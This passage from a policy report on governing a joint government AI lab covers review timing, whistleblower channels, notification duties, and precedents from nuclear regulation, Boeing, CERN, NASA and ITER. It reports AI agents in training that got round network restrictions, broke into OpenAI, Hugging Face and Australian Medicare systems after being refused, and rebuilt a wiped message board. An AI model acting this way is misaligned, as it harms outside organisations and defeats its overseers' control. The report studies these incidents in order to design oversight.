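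More frequent visits won't help if inspectors need longer to understand a model than the lab needs to build the next one. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose that labs publish two numbers for every new generation of models. One is the time to build, from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The other is the time to check, which is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review with contents fixed in advance.

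Suppose the nine-government lab finishes a new model every four months, and its only review team needs six months for each. The team reviews the first model from month 4 to month 10, and the second, which was ready in month 8, from month 10 to month 16. By then the lab has finished its fourth model, and the team is only starting on the third. A second team would stop the backlog from growing, but the lab would still finish each model two months before the review of the previous one ended.

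Rosenbacke and colleagues say a lab has "review debt" when it trains or releases a new model before anyone has adequately assessed the important open questions about the last one. They want each lab to announce in advance which checks it will complete before taking the next step. They don't claim that checking must always be faster than building, but they want labs to compare how long each takes and use the comparison as a warning that pressure is growing.

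A delegate with no technical training can interpret both numbers, but not the record of 69 failed break-ins. However, a lab could start the building clock late, or narrow the review so that it finished quickly. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that an independent supervisor keep both clocks and the raw logs, and publish any change in how it counts. They also concede that a review's length doesn't show how good it is. They draw the idea from fields such as banking and medicine, and admit that the theories they cite don't show it will work.

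Their main case from AI concerns OpenAI. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that the company was training and testing got round network restrictions and broke into parts of its systems and those of Hugging Face, a software company. OpenAI's engineers had full access and saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but they understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. A useful witness has to recognise a problem as well as see it, so the 80% in the example may be optimistic.

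### Channels for dissent

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposed a dissent channel for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches people at every mental task. Technical staff could use it to report safety concerns, and the project would have to resolve each concern, not just record it. A surrogate would argue the case so that the person who raised the concern could stay anonymous.

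Anonymity is harder to keep in a small team. If only two researchers have read the near misses, a complaint about them must have come from one of the two, even if someone else presents it. Rosenbacke and colleagues would tell the independent supervisor, but not the public, who had objected to a decision. They also want the objection recorded before the decision is made, while it can still change something. They compare the protection they propose for objectors to the cord on a Toyota assembly line, which any worker may pull to stop the whole factory without being punished.

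It also matters who passes the complaint on. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence warnings. In 1979, any government official could write a CRITIC message, but only the National Security Agency could send it to its final destination. If management had that role in a joint lab, it could hold back complaints about itself.

Staff who expect to suffer for using a channel will avoid it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali and colleagues point out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report breaches of the law, while the risks that worried Kokotajlo and others weren't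 illegal. Those laws may not protect someone who reports that a lab resumed a run after misreading a test, since that may not be illegal either.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before the US Congress, would go further. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November. Hastings-Woodhouse would require only a reasonable belief that speaking up makes a catastrophe less likely, which would cover the tester who is 30% sure about the answer format.

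A lab founded by treaty might fall outside such laws, because international organisations usually have immunity from national courts and settle staff disputes internally. Its founding agreement would then have to protect staff who complain. That protection couldn't be complete immunity, because a spy on the staff could then file a complaint before stealing the model and escape punishment.

Protection will also bring in more mistaken complaints. If it raises the tester's correct reports from four to six and the false ones from two to six, only half of the reports will be correct. That is worthwhile for a council whose inspectors can check 12 reports in 100 runs, but less so for one that can only guess which reports are correct.

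### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the company's technical contact for the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks.

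The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. In September a news site claimed that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. While looking for the source of the leak, OpenAI's security team asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on the app Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist.

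OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for violating clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI told National Public Radio the researchers had violated the policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside group. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said the breach went further than the researchers had publicly described, but did not say what it was. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company hadn't approved the use of Signal, though this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

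The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say nobody explained in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak wrote that his managers objected to how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets from it first. Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she immediately reported the one sensitive message she opened by mistake. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

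OpenAI has not published its evidence and says it generally keeps employment matters private, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The effect on other staff may be the same either way. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders, although he is not a neutral source. In the earlier example, if a dismissal halved the share of witnesses who report, complaints would catch 20% of problems instead of 40%.

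In a letter to OpenAI's leadership, the three asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi called such rules a key early test of whether the company meant what it said about open discussion. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's main recommendations.

On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information, and to answer their questions by 13 November. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, they also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast. If that is accurate,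 the employees did raise the problem, but only with executives whose schedule the warning threatened.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so. The three researchers regard the terms as a retreat from the access OpenAI had promised. As of late November, there was no public sign that the company had reinstated the researchers or that they had sued.

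A joint lab could decide in advance who would judge such a dispute. If management wanted to dismiss a tester who had complained to the council in the past two years, it would first have to give written reasons to a reviewer outside the lab, who could see the confidential evidence and question both sides. The delegates would still have to rely on the reviewer's judgment, but the reviewer wouldn't be the subject of the complaint.

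### Does monitoring make the work worse?

Close supervision can also damage the work it is supposed to protect. Dan Honig argued this about foreign aid in *Navigation by Judgment* (2018), which draws on more than 14,000 projects by nine aid agencies. He found that agencies that gave field staff more freedom did better in unpredictable places and on tasks whose results are hard to measure. Under tight control from headquarters, staff tended to pursue whatever they could count. Control worked better for tasks such as building roads, where headquarters can learn most of what it needs to know from counts.

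In *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, which uses the Los Angeles Police Department as its example, the economist Canice Prendergast argues that outside monitoring can make officials too anxious about being investigated. A tester who faces an inquiry after every odd result may stop running optional tests.

Honig's conditions fit an AI lab rather well. Its staff work on problems nobody has faced before, and no single number measures how carefully a test was done. A council that set its testers a quota would probably get more tests, with less thought put into each.

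But when an aid project fails, the agency can usually try something else. Freedom may be the wrong choice where a single failure could be irreversible, even if it improves the average result.

The council can leave everyday research alone and inspect only the work behind reserved decisions, without setting any targets. An inspector could pick ten of the 69 failures at random and ask the testers to rerun them with a different answer format, which might take a day. The sample would include at least one of the 22 near misses about 98% of the time.

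## Duties to notify governments and what should trigger them

A notification duty requires the lab to tell governments about a defined event within a set time, without waiting for an inspection or a complaint. It has seven parts, and a weakness in any one can make the others useless.

| Part | In the nine-government lab | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A model in training enters a computer it has no permission to use | Nobody notices |
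| Threshold | Every entry counts, harmful or not | The lab reports only "significant" entries and decides which those are |
| Clock | 24 hours from the first sign | The time runs from the end of an investigation, so a slow one delays the notice |
| Recipient | A duty officer in each capital | The notice goes to an inbox that nobody reads at night |
| Content | Which model, what it did, what the staff don't yet know | The recipient can't interpret the facts |
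| Consequence | The run stops until inspectors have seen the records | The governments file the notice and training goes on |
| Penalty | A director who reports late can't start any run without the council for a year | The lab pays a fine, which comes out of its owners' money |

The last row is specific to joint labs, because their shareholders are the governments that should have received the notice. A fine would hurt those governments, just as it hurts the shareholders of a private company.

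### Five kinds of trigger

A trigger is more useful to a council if its members can tell for themselves that it has gone off.

| Trigger | Who can tell that it has gone off | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar, such as a report every quarter | Anyone | Whatever happens between reports |
| Computing power, such as a report at every doubling | Whoever meters the processors | Dangerous abilities that come from better methods |
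| Measured capability, such as a test score | The staff who run the test | Abilities that nobody tests for |
| Incident, such as a break-in | Whoever notices it and recognises it | Incidents that nobody notices |
| Change of plan, such as giving a model internet access | The staff, or an inspector who compares the plan with the practice | Dangers that were in the original plan |

Delegates can check the first two triggers without help, but neither indicates much about danger. The other three are closer to what worries the governments, but checking them depends more on the technical staff.

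Hastings-Woodhouse would combine the first three in her hypothetical US government project. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up computing by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a predefined list. She wants several triggers because a model can become dangerous during training and its abilities can surprise its developers.

Her computing trigger uses "effective compute", which also counts improvements in method that get more out of the same processors. She notes that in 2025 OpenAI's safety rules called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A hundredfold increase would therefore trigger six, three and two rounds of tests, respectively. Effective compute is a better guide to ability than processor hours, but a government can't measure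 it directly and has to ask the staff how much their methods have improved.

She also shows how limited an earlier American duty to notify was. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to tell the government about plans to train models with more than 10^26 operations (basic steps of arithmetic) and to share the results of their safety tests. It did not prescribe particular tests or require a report when a model showed a particular ability. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

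### How far below the limit

Hastings-Woodhouse's other rule is that the threshold for reporting an ability should come before the threshold for stopping, with a "significant buffer" between them. She doesn't say how large the buffer should be, but the nine governments can estimate it.

Their model gains 19 tasks every two weeks. Suppose the staff test it every two weeks, and the governments need another two weeks to act on a result. The staff take four days to write the paper, and the council takes ten to decide. In the worst case, the model falls just short of the reporting threshold at one test, gains 19 tasks before the next, and gains another 19 before the council votes if training continues. The reporting threshold must therefore be at least 38 below the limit of 50, so it can be no higher than 12.

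The model's earlier score, the one missing from the forty-page paper, was also 12. With this threshold, the lab would have notified the governments two weeks before the score of 31.

This calculation assumes the scores are accurate. If the answer format can make a score 22 too low, the threshold has to fall by another 22, to −10, and no test result would give enough warning. The governments would then need a notice after every test, whatever the score, which is a calendar trigger again.

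### Three American nuclear rules

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 may contain the broadest notification duty on record. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and a joint committee of Congress to oversee it, and required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities.

The commission couldn't claim that an event was too small to mention, because the duty had no threshold. It also had no deadline, list of contents or penalty. The duty had force because the committee could hire its own experts and handled bills on atomic energy, so by withholding information the commission would offend the people who wrote its laws. Nine delegates with other jobs would get much less from a duty with the same wording. Congress abolished the committee in 1977, but American intelligence agencies owe the same duty to Congress's intelligence committees, and it expressly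 covers significant planned activities.

The rules for American nuclear power plants are narrower, and one of them, 10 CFR 50.59, covers changes. Every plant has a safety analysis report that describes the plant and the accidents its designers considered. The operator may change the plant or its procedures, or run a test the report doesn't describe, without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first, as long as the plant's technical specifications stay the same and the change meets none of eight criteria. One criterion is a more than minimal increase in how often an accident in the report would happen. Another is the possibility of a type of accident that isn't in the report. If a change meets any of the criteria, the operator needs an amendment to its licence before going ahead. Otherwise it must keep a written record of why none applied and send the NRC a summary at least every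 two years.

A joint lab could copy this rule if it first recorded what the council had approved, including the training data, the tools the model may use, its internet access and the tests. The criterion about a different type of accident would be especially useful, because the staff could apply it without estimating a probability. For example, a model with live internet access can do harm in ways that an isolated model can't, however unlikely those harms are. The staff would still decide whether a change met the criteria, but they would have to record their reasons so that an inspector could read them later. This would be less demanding than a safety case, which would require them to argue that the next step is safe.

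The companion rule, 10 CFR 50.72, covers events. In 2025, when the White House ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations, the rule gave operators one hour to report a declared emergency, four hours to report events such as a shutdown required by the plant's technical specifications, and eight hours to report conditions such as serious damage to a main safety barrier. After the first report, an operator had to tell the NRC immediately if the situation got worse, and keep a line open if the NRC asked.

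Most of these events, such as a reactor shutdown, are easy to recognise. One of the four-hour triggers takes no engineering knowledge to apply. The operator must call the NRC if it plans a press release about an event that affects public health or safety, so that the NRC doesn't learn of the event from the news.

### A change that Boeing didn't fully report

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator's understanding of a design is out of date. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's command. It was originally meant for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. During development, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the most it could move the horizontal tail at one time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after MCAS acted on a faulty sensor reading, and 346 people died.

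In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) group that decides how much training pilots need. One of them learned in November 2016 that the flight-control system MCAS now worked at low speeds, but neither told the FAA group. The group's 2017 report on pilot training left out MCAS, as did the aircraft's manuals. Only one of the two pilots stood trial, and a jury later acquitted him.

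The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people responsible for training said they did not. Boeing could therefore have met a duty to "inform the FAA" without informing the people whose decisions depended on the change. A notification duty should specify which decision a fact affects and require notice to whoever makes that decision.

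A trigger that needs no judgment might also have helped. Engineers had to judge whether the extended MCAS was more dangerous, but anyone could see that the figure had changed from 0.6 to 2.5. If staff must give notice of every change to a number in an approved document, they don't first have to agree that the change matters.

Boeing also showed why a company shouldn't set the threshold for its own duty to notify. In 2017 Boeing's engineers found that an alert meant to tell pilots when two sensors disagreed didn't work on most 737 MAX aircraft. The company decided this wasn't a safety problem and told the FAA only after the first crash.

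### What the new AI laws require

Europe, California and New York now have notification duties written for large AI models.

| Rule | What triggers a notice | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, large models | Training that passes 10^25 operations | Two weeks after the developer passes the threshold or knows that it will | European Commission |
| EU AI Act, serious incidents | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay" | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
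| EU code of practice | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for the rest | AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or in the 24-hour case a suitable authority such as the police |
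| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours from determining that it happened | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

The EU duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code of practice is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show they comply with the law. It also requires updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved. California's law has been in force since January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026), with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

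Nearly all of these incident triggers apply only after harm has occurred. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A near miss that hurts nobody will usually not count as a critical safety incident.

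SB 53 also has a time-based trigger. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

Many such laws are weak on internal use, which matters because a lab has its most capable models before it releases them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU. In most of them, it found, "deploy" could be read to include internal use, though a lab's lawyers could presumably read it the other way. The paper proposes that labs give selected government agencies details of a system's abilities, tests and safeguards before they start using it internally. Governments that jointly own a lab can require this in its founding agreement, without a statute.

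### Eighty-three days to tell Australia

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it never meant to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One of the model's tasks was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the answer in published statistics. According to the company's statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model then got into the non-public part of a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

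Documents tabled in parliament in November show how long it took for news of the breach to be passed on. The stages below follow Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), except for the date of the briefing, which comes from KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). Dates are Australian, so the breach is listed as 19 June, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

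| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 |
| From the record to an email to the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| From there to a technical briefing by OpenAI | 19 to 22 September | 3 |

Deadlines that run from discovery could have shortened only the second stage, not the first, which was the longest. A 72-hour deadline would have brought the news to Australia 26 days sooner, by 15 August, and a 15-day deadline would have brought it 14 days sooner.

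But the new laws might not have required any notice. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*), and OpenAI found no sign that the model had seen patient records. Nobody died or was hurt, and nothing made public suggests that the model deceived OpenAI, so SB 53 doesn't seem to cover the case. The EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches comes closer, but that notice would have gone to Brussels rather than the Australian government.

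The other triggers would have done little better. A quarterly report at the end of June would have omitted the breach, because a calendar trigger covers only what the lab already knows. Under a capability trigger, governments might have learned that the model was good at breaking into computers, but not that it had broken into this one. A computing trigger was irrelevant.

A change-of-plan trigger could have produced a notice before the breach if using a model with fewer safeguards and live internet access departed from OpenAI's normal practice. Whether it did is not publicly known. Even with a notice, an official who read that the model would be looking up public health statistics might well have thought the task harmless.

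An incident trigger with a very low threshold, such as any case of a model getting past a refusal of access, is the most likely to have worked. The portal had refused the agent, and *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent "didn't accept no for an answer". Software can look for such events as they happen. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught this one and paged staff for urgent review. It has also replaced live internet access in these research environments with stored copies of web pages.

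The notice also went to the wrong recipient and didn't make clear what had happened. OpenAI wrote to an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. The email arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, and the agency's staff first looked at it on Friday afternoon. It described a "security vulnerability", so they began by checking whether the vulnerability was real, which took until the following Tuesday. KBIA reports that the Australian government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until the technical briefing, twelve days after the email arrived.

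The first notice also seems to have been wrong on one point. The email said that OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (such as passwords or access keys), but the statement in IT-Online, from late September, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. First reports are often wrong, and a deadline short enough to be useful will make them wrong more often. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry in October that it is better to inform "even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He is right if the duty also requires the lab to correct its first notice, which the code's regular updates would encourage.

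Australia may make such reports compulsory under laws planned for 2027, and Kwon said OpenAI would support that. Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australian agencies hadn't detected the breach themselves. If OpenAI had said nothing, Australia might never have found out. A lab that expects the same punishment whether or not it reports an event has a reason to keep quiet, so the penalty for failing to report has to be much heavier than the penalty for an event reported promptly.

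### What OpenAI's engineers saw in May

In the Medicare case, nobody at OpenAI noticed the breach for weeks. Before the attack on Hugging Face, engineers saw the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until July. A duty to report "serious incidents" would not have produced a report in May, whether the deadline was 24 hours or 15 days, because the people who saw the traffic didn't think it was a serious incident.

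A duty to report any traffic to a destination outside an approved list would have required a notice in May. But engineers with full access had failed to understand the traffic, so officials reading the notice probably would have too. The notice would have been useful mainly as a dated record to compare with later ones.

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an event that would have been easier to act on. After OpenAI rebuilt the service its agents had been using and wiped the message board they had set up there, the agents built a new board within days of the evaluations restarting. Anyone could see that the fix had failed without understanding the traffic, so a rule could require that any problem that comes back after the staff have fixed it be reported straight to the governments.

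Notices can also prompt other labs to check their own records. Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure and found three cases, later four, in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face attack had led it to review old training and evaluation runs. No single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, according to the page introducing *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on the attack by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. A notification duty should therefore require the lab to search its records for similar cases, and the governments should pass the warning to other labs with the secrets removed.

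### Too many notices

Low thresholds and automatic triggers would have helped in both cases, but they also produce many notices about harmless events. Suppose 100 unusual events happen at the nine-government lab in a year and two of them are serious. A moderate rule that flags 90% of the serious events and 20% of the harmless ones would send the council about 21 notices, of which 8% concern serious events. A stricter rule that flags every serious event and 60% of the harmless ones would send about 61 notices, of which 3% concern serious events.

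Suppose the council's advisers have time to examine only 20 notices properly and can't tell beforehand which ones matter. On average, they will find 1.7 of the two serious events under the moderate rule and 0.7 under the stricter rule. Although the stricter rule triggers a notice for every serious event, it does better only if the advisers can examine more than about 55 notices a year.

Penalties make this worse. Suppose a notice costs management €50,000 in staff time and delay, and the penalty for missing a serious event is as bad for management as losing €10 million. Management is then better off reporting any event with more than a 0.5% chance of being serious. The average event in this example has a 2% chance, so management will report nearly everything. A management that wanted to hide a bad result could also over-report on purpose, to make that result harder to notice among the other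 notices.

The governments can keep the low threshold if a small technical office that works for the council screens the 61 notices before they reach the delegates. If the office passes on 90% of the serious ones and 10% of the harmless ones, the delegates get about eight notices a year, and nearly one in four is serious. They miss a few serious events, the same share as under the moderate rule, but read about a third as many notices as they would under that rule. However, the office needs people who can tell a serious event from a harmless one, and the governments were already short of them.

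Some notices should skip the office because recognising their urgency takes no expertise. Examples are notices of a problem that returns after a repair or a break-in at an outside organisation. The governments need a channel for these notices that works at any hour. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests modelling it on the CRITIC system for intelligence warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The US State Department still runs exercises that aim to deliver such a message in under ten minutes. A similar exercise in Canberra would have revealed, before anything had gone wrong, that an email sent at 2.42 in the morning could go unread for a day and a half.

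## Late discovery of trouble in large science projects

A duty to notify works well for events that happen on a particular day, such as a break-in. It works less well when a project is slowly running out of time or money, because no single event triggers the duty and the people who can see the trouble coming have reasons to wait. Particle colliders, space telescopes and fusion reactors are useful cases because governments pay for them, specialists run them, and anyone can later compare what the governing body believed with what the machine cost.

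### Reasons to wait

The trouble often starts with the first budget, because a project's backers estimate its cost while seeking approval and before the design is finished. When the United States signed an agreement in 2006 to help build ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, it understood that the design was 80 to 90% complete. GAO's *Fusion Energy* (2014), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, states that the design was actually about 40% complete.

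Staff who discover the real cost may also fear losing the project. Suppose a council has approved a machine for €5 billion and thinks it is worth €6 billion, and the director learns that it will cost €7 billion. If he says so after spending €0.5 billion, the council faces another €6.5 billion for something worth €6 billion, and it should cancel. If he waits until he has spent €3 billion, the council needs only €4 billion more and should continue. The council decides sensibly each time, and the director gets his machine by reporting late. The fear is realistic, since the US Congress cancelled a giant collider in Texas in 1993 after spending about $2 billion on it.

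Shared projects have a further problem if the members contribute in kind. ITER's members mostly deliver components instead of cash, so no government gets a bill for the whole reactor. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) explains that each member must work out the value of its own contribution in its own currency.

Councils mostly see summaries. Managers at several levels may reduce a detailed list of problems to a single date or a colour on a chart, and a delegate can't tell how much they left out.

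### CERN's missing 850 million francs

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is probably the closest existing thing to a joint lab. In 2001 it had 20 member states, whose delegates formed its Council, and it was building the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) under a financial plan from 1996. That September, a full count of the cost of finishing the collider and its experiments showed that CERN was 850 million Swiss francs short. CERN's director-general, Maiani (2002), noted in *Changing the culture of big science* that this was 18% of the cost of materials, about the same percentage as the overrun on the laboratory's previous big collider. But the LHC cost three times as much, so the shortfall in francs was far larger.

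CERN had found the gap itself, but the governments had no explanation of why that had taken five years. In December, the Council set up an external review under Robert Aymar, who was then running ITER (CERN, 2001). It required an interim report in March and a final one in June. It also froze 5% of the next year's budget, or 53 million francs, until it had seen new plans. Delegates could take these steps without technical knowledge of superconducting magnets.

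Aymar's committee thought the collider's design was excellent and the staff were competent, but it found "serious weaknesses" in cost control, contract management and financial reporting (CERN, 2002). For instance, CERN had left staff salaries out of its project costs, according to Physics Today's *Recipe for LHC Success* (2002). Suppose a job needs 2 million francs of materials and 3 million of staff time, and a contractor offers to do it for 4 million. CERN's books would put the in-house cost at only 2 million, so CERN would do the job itself and spend a million more than the contractor would have charged.

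Aymar's account suggests inattention more than concealment. In the CERN Bulletin's *A view from outside*, he said staff had not been conscious of cost and wanted the physics and technology to be as perfect as possible. He also said CERN had not given the collider enough priority since 1996.

CERN moved 500 million francs to the LHC from other work, stretched the payments to 2010 and planned to shut two older accelerators for the whole of 2005. The LHC's planned start slipped two years to 2007, and it eventually started in 2008. Ian Halliday, a British delegate, told Physics Today that the review solved neither the delays nor the overruns. "But at least we are beginning to get a clear picture," he added.

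CERN also adopted earned-value reporting, which compares what a project has spent with the budgeted cost of the work completed so far. Any delegate can follow the comparison. For example, if a team has spent 50 million francs on work budgeted at 40 million, each franc has bought 80 centimes' worth of planned work.

### Seven red reports in nine quarters

An agency full of engineers can be as badly informed as a council of diplomats. In July 2008, NASA's leaders approved a budget and launch date for the James Webb Space Telescope, believing it had a 70% chance of launching in June 2014 for nearly $5 billion. Two years later, Senator Barbara Mikulski asked for an independent review, and NASA appointed a panel chaired by John Casani of its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The panel concluded in its *James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) Independent Comprehensive Review Panel (ICRP) Final Report* (2010)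 that the project had never had any chance of meeting that budget or schedule.

The project team's budget for the telescope simply matched the president's latest budget request, and the team hadn't added up the cost of each task. The figures therefore reflected what the government had planned to spend rather than what the telescope needed. The budget also left out problems the team already knew about.

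The reserve for 2011 was 91% of the project's planned spending that year, well above the 25% required by the centre managing the telescope, but only because the team had assumed that spending would by then have fallen 58% from its peak. On most projects, spending is still rising at that stage, so the plan was less cautious than it would have looked to anyone reading only the totals.

NASA's leaders did receive warnings. The agency's own cost estimators had put the total about $0.5 billion above what the leaders approved, but the outside board advising them was free to set that estimate aside. Then, in seven of the nine quarters after approval, headquarters received reports rating the project "red" on cost. NASA's leaders took this to mean that the main contractor was overspending, and they added money a little at a time. The panel found that the parts NASA managed itself had overrun by about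 the same percentage as the contractor's.

The project sent monthly and quarterly reports to several levels of management, but no level had analysts to check the figures. The panel called this "over reporting and under reviewing". A red rating doesn't show whether a project needs another $50 million or another $1.5 billion.

Meanwhile, the team stayed within each year's budget by postponing work, which the panel said can double or triple the work's cost because other tasks depend on it. At that rate, the $50 million to $70 million of work that slipped from 2008 to 2009 would cost $100 million to $210 million.

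The panel reported 27 months after NASA approved the budget. It estimated that the project would cost about $6.5 billion in total and launch in September 2015 at the earliest. SpaceNews reported that experts feared the extra cost would eliminate other planned observatories. NASA accepted the recommendations and, according to Spaceflight Now, reorganised the project so that it reported directly to the Administrator's office.

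Even the panel that reviewed the James Webb Space Telescope was too optimistic about its cost and launch date. The panel said it had no time to make an independent cost estimate, and its launch date depended on NASA getting about $250 million extra in each of the next two years. NASA didn't get the full amount. The telescope launched in December 2021 and cost nearly $10 billion.

### ITER's official schedule

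ITER's founding agreement requires an independent review of management every two years, a safeguard that should have prevented this. William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, led the 2013 assessment with two other Americans, according to Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014).

In July 2010 the ITER Council, made up of senior officials from the seven members, approved an official schedule that Madia's team later found unreliable. GAO reports that staff had drawn up schedules they thought were more realistic, but senior managers insisted on the official one and didn't let staff challenge it openly. The Council lacked information that staff already had and that any delegate could have understood.

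The assessors also blamed the Council. It acted only on unanimous decisions, and politics often swayed its votes. Science (2014) reported that this had done great damage to cost and schedule. Dividing the work among the members made this worse. *Pull together for fusion* describes how Europe was to build seven of the nine sectors of the reactor's vacuum vessel and South Korea the other two, with different manufacturing techniques and tolerances, so that one change could force many others.

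The Council then tried to keep the assessment quiet. When the Council received the results, ITER Organization's *ITER Council takes important management and technical decisions* (2013) publicly described the project as entering a phase of "unprecedented technical complexity and challenges". In their own summary, leaked to the *New Yorker*, the assessors warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control". The Council limited the full report to its members and a few senior managers. Its chair, Robert Iotti, told *Science* that outsiders might have taken the project for a major failure.

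He had reason to worry, because the senator in charge of funding the American share was threatening to cut it off. Delegates who oversee a joint lab also have to defend it to their finance ministries, so they can have the same reason as its staff to keep bad news to themselves.

An Indian team had raised many of the same problems in 2011. Iotti told Physics Today that this time the Council would act. ITER Organization's *ITER Council approves actions to improve project management* (2014) announced that the Council had approved reforms in response to every recommendation. The Council also began looking for a new director-general, and Iotti expected to cut the number of senior managers by at least half.

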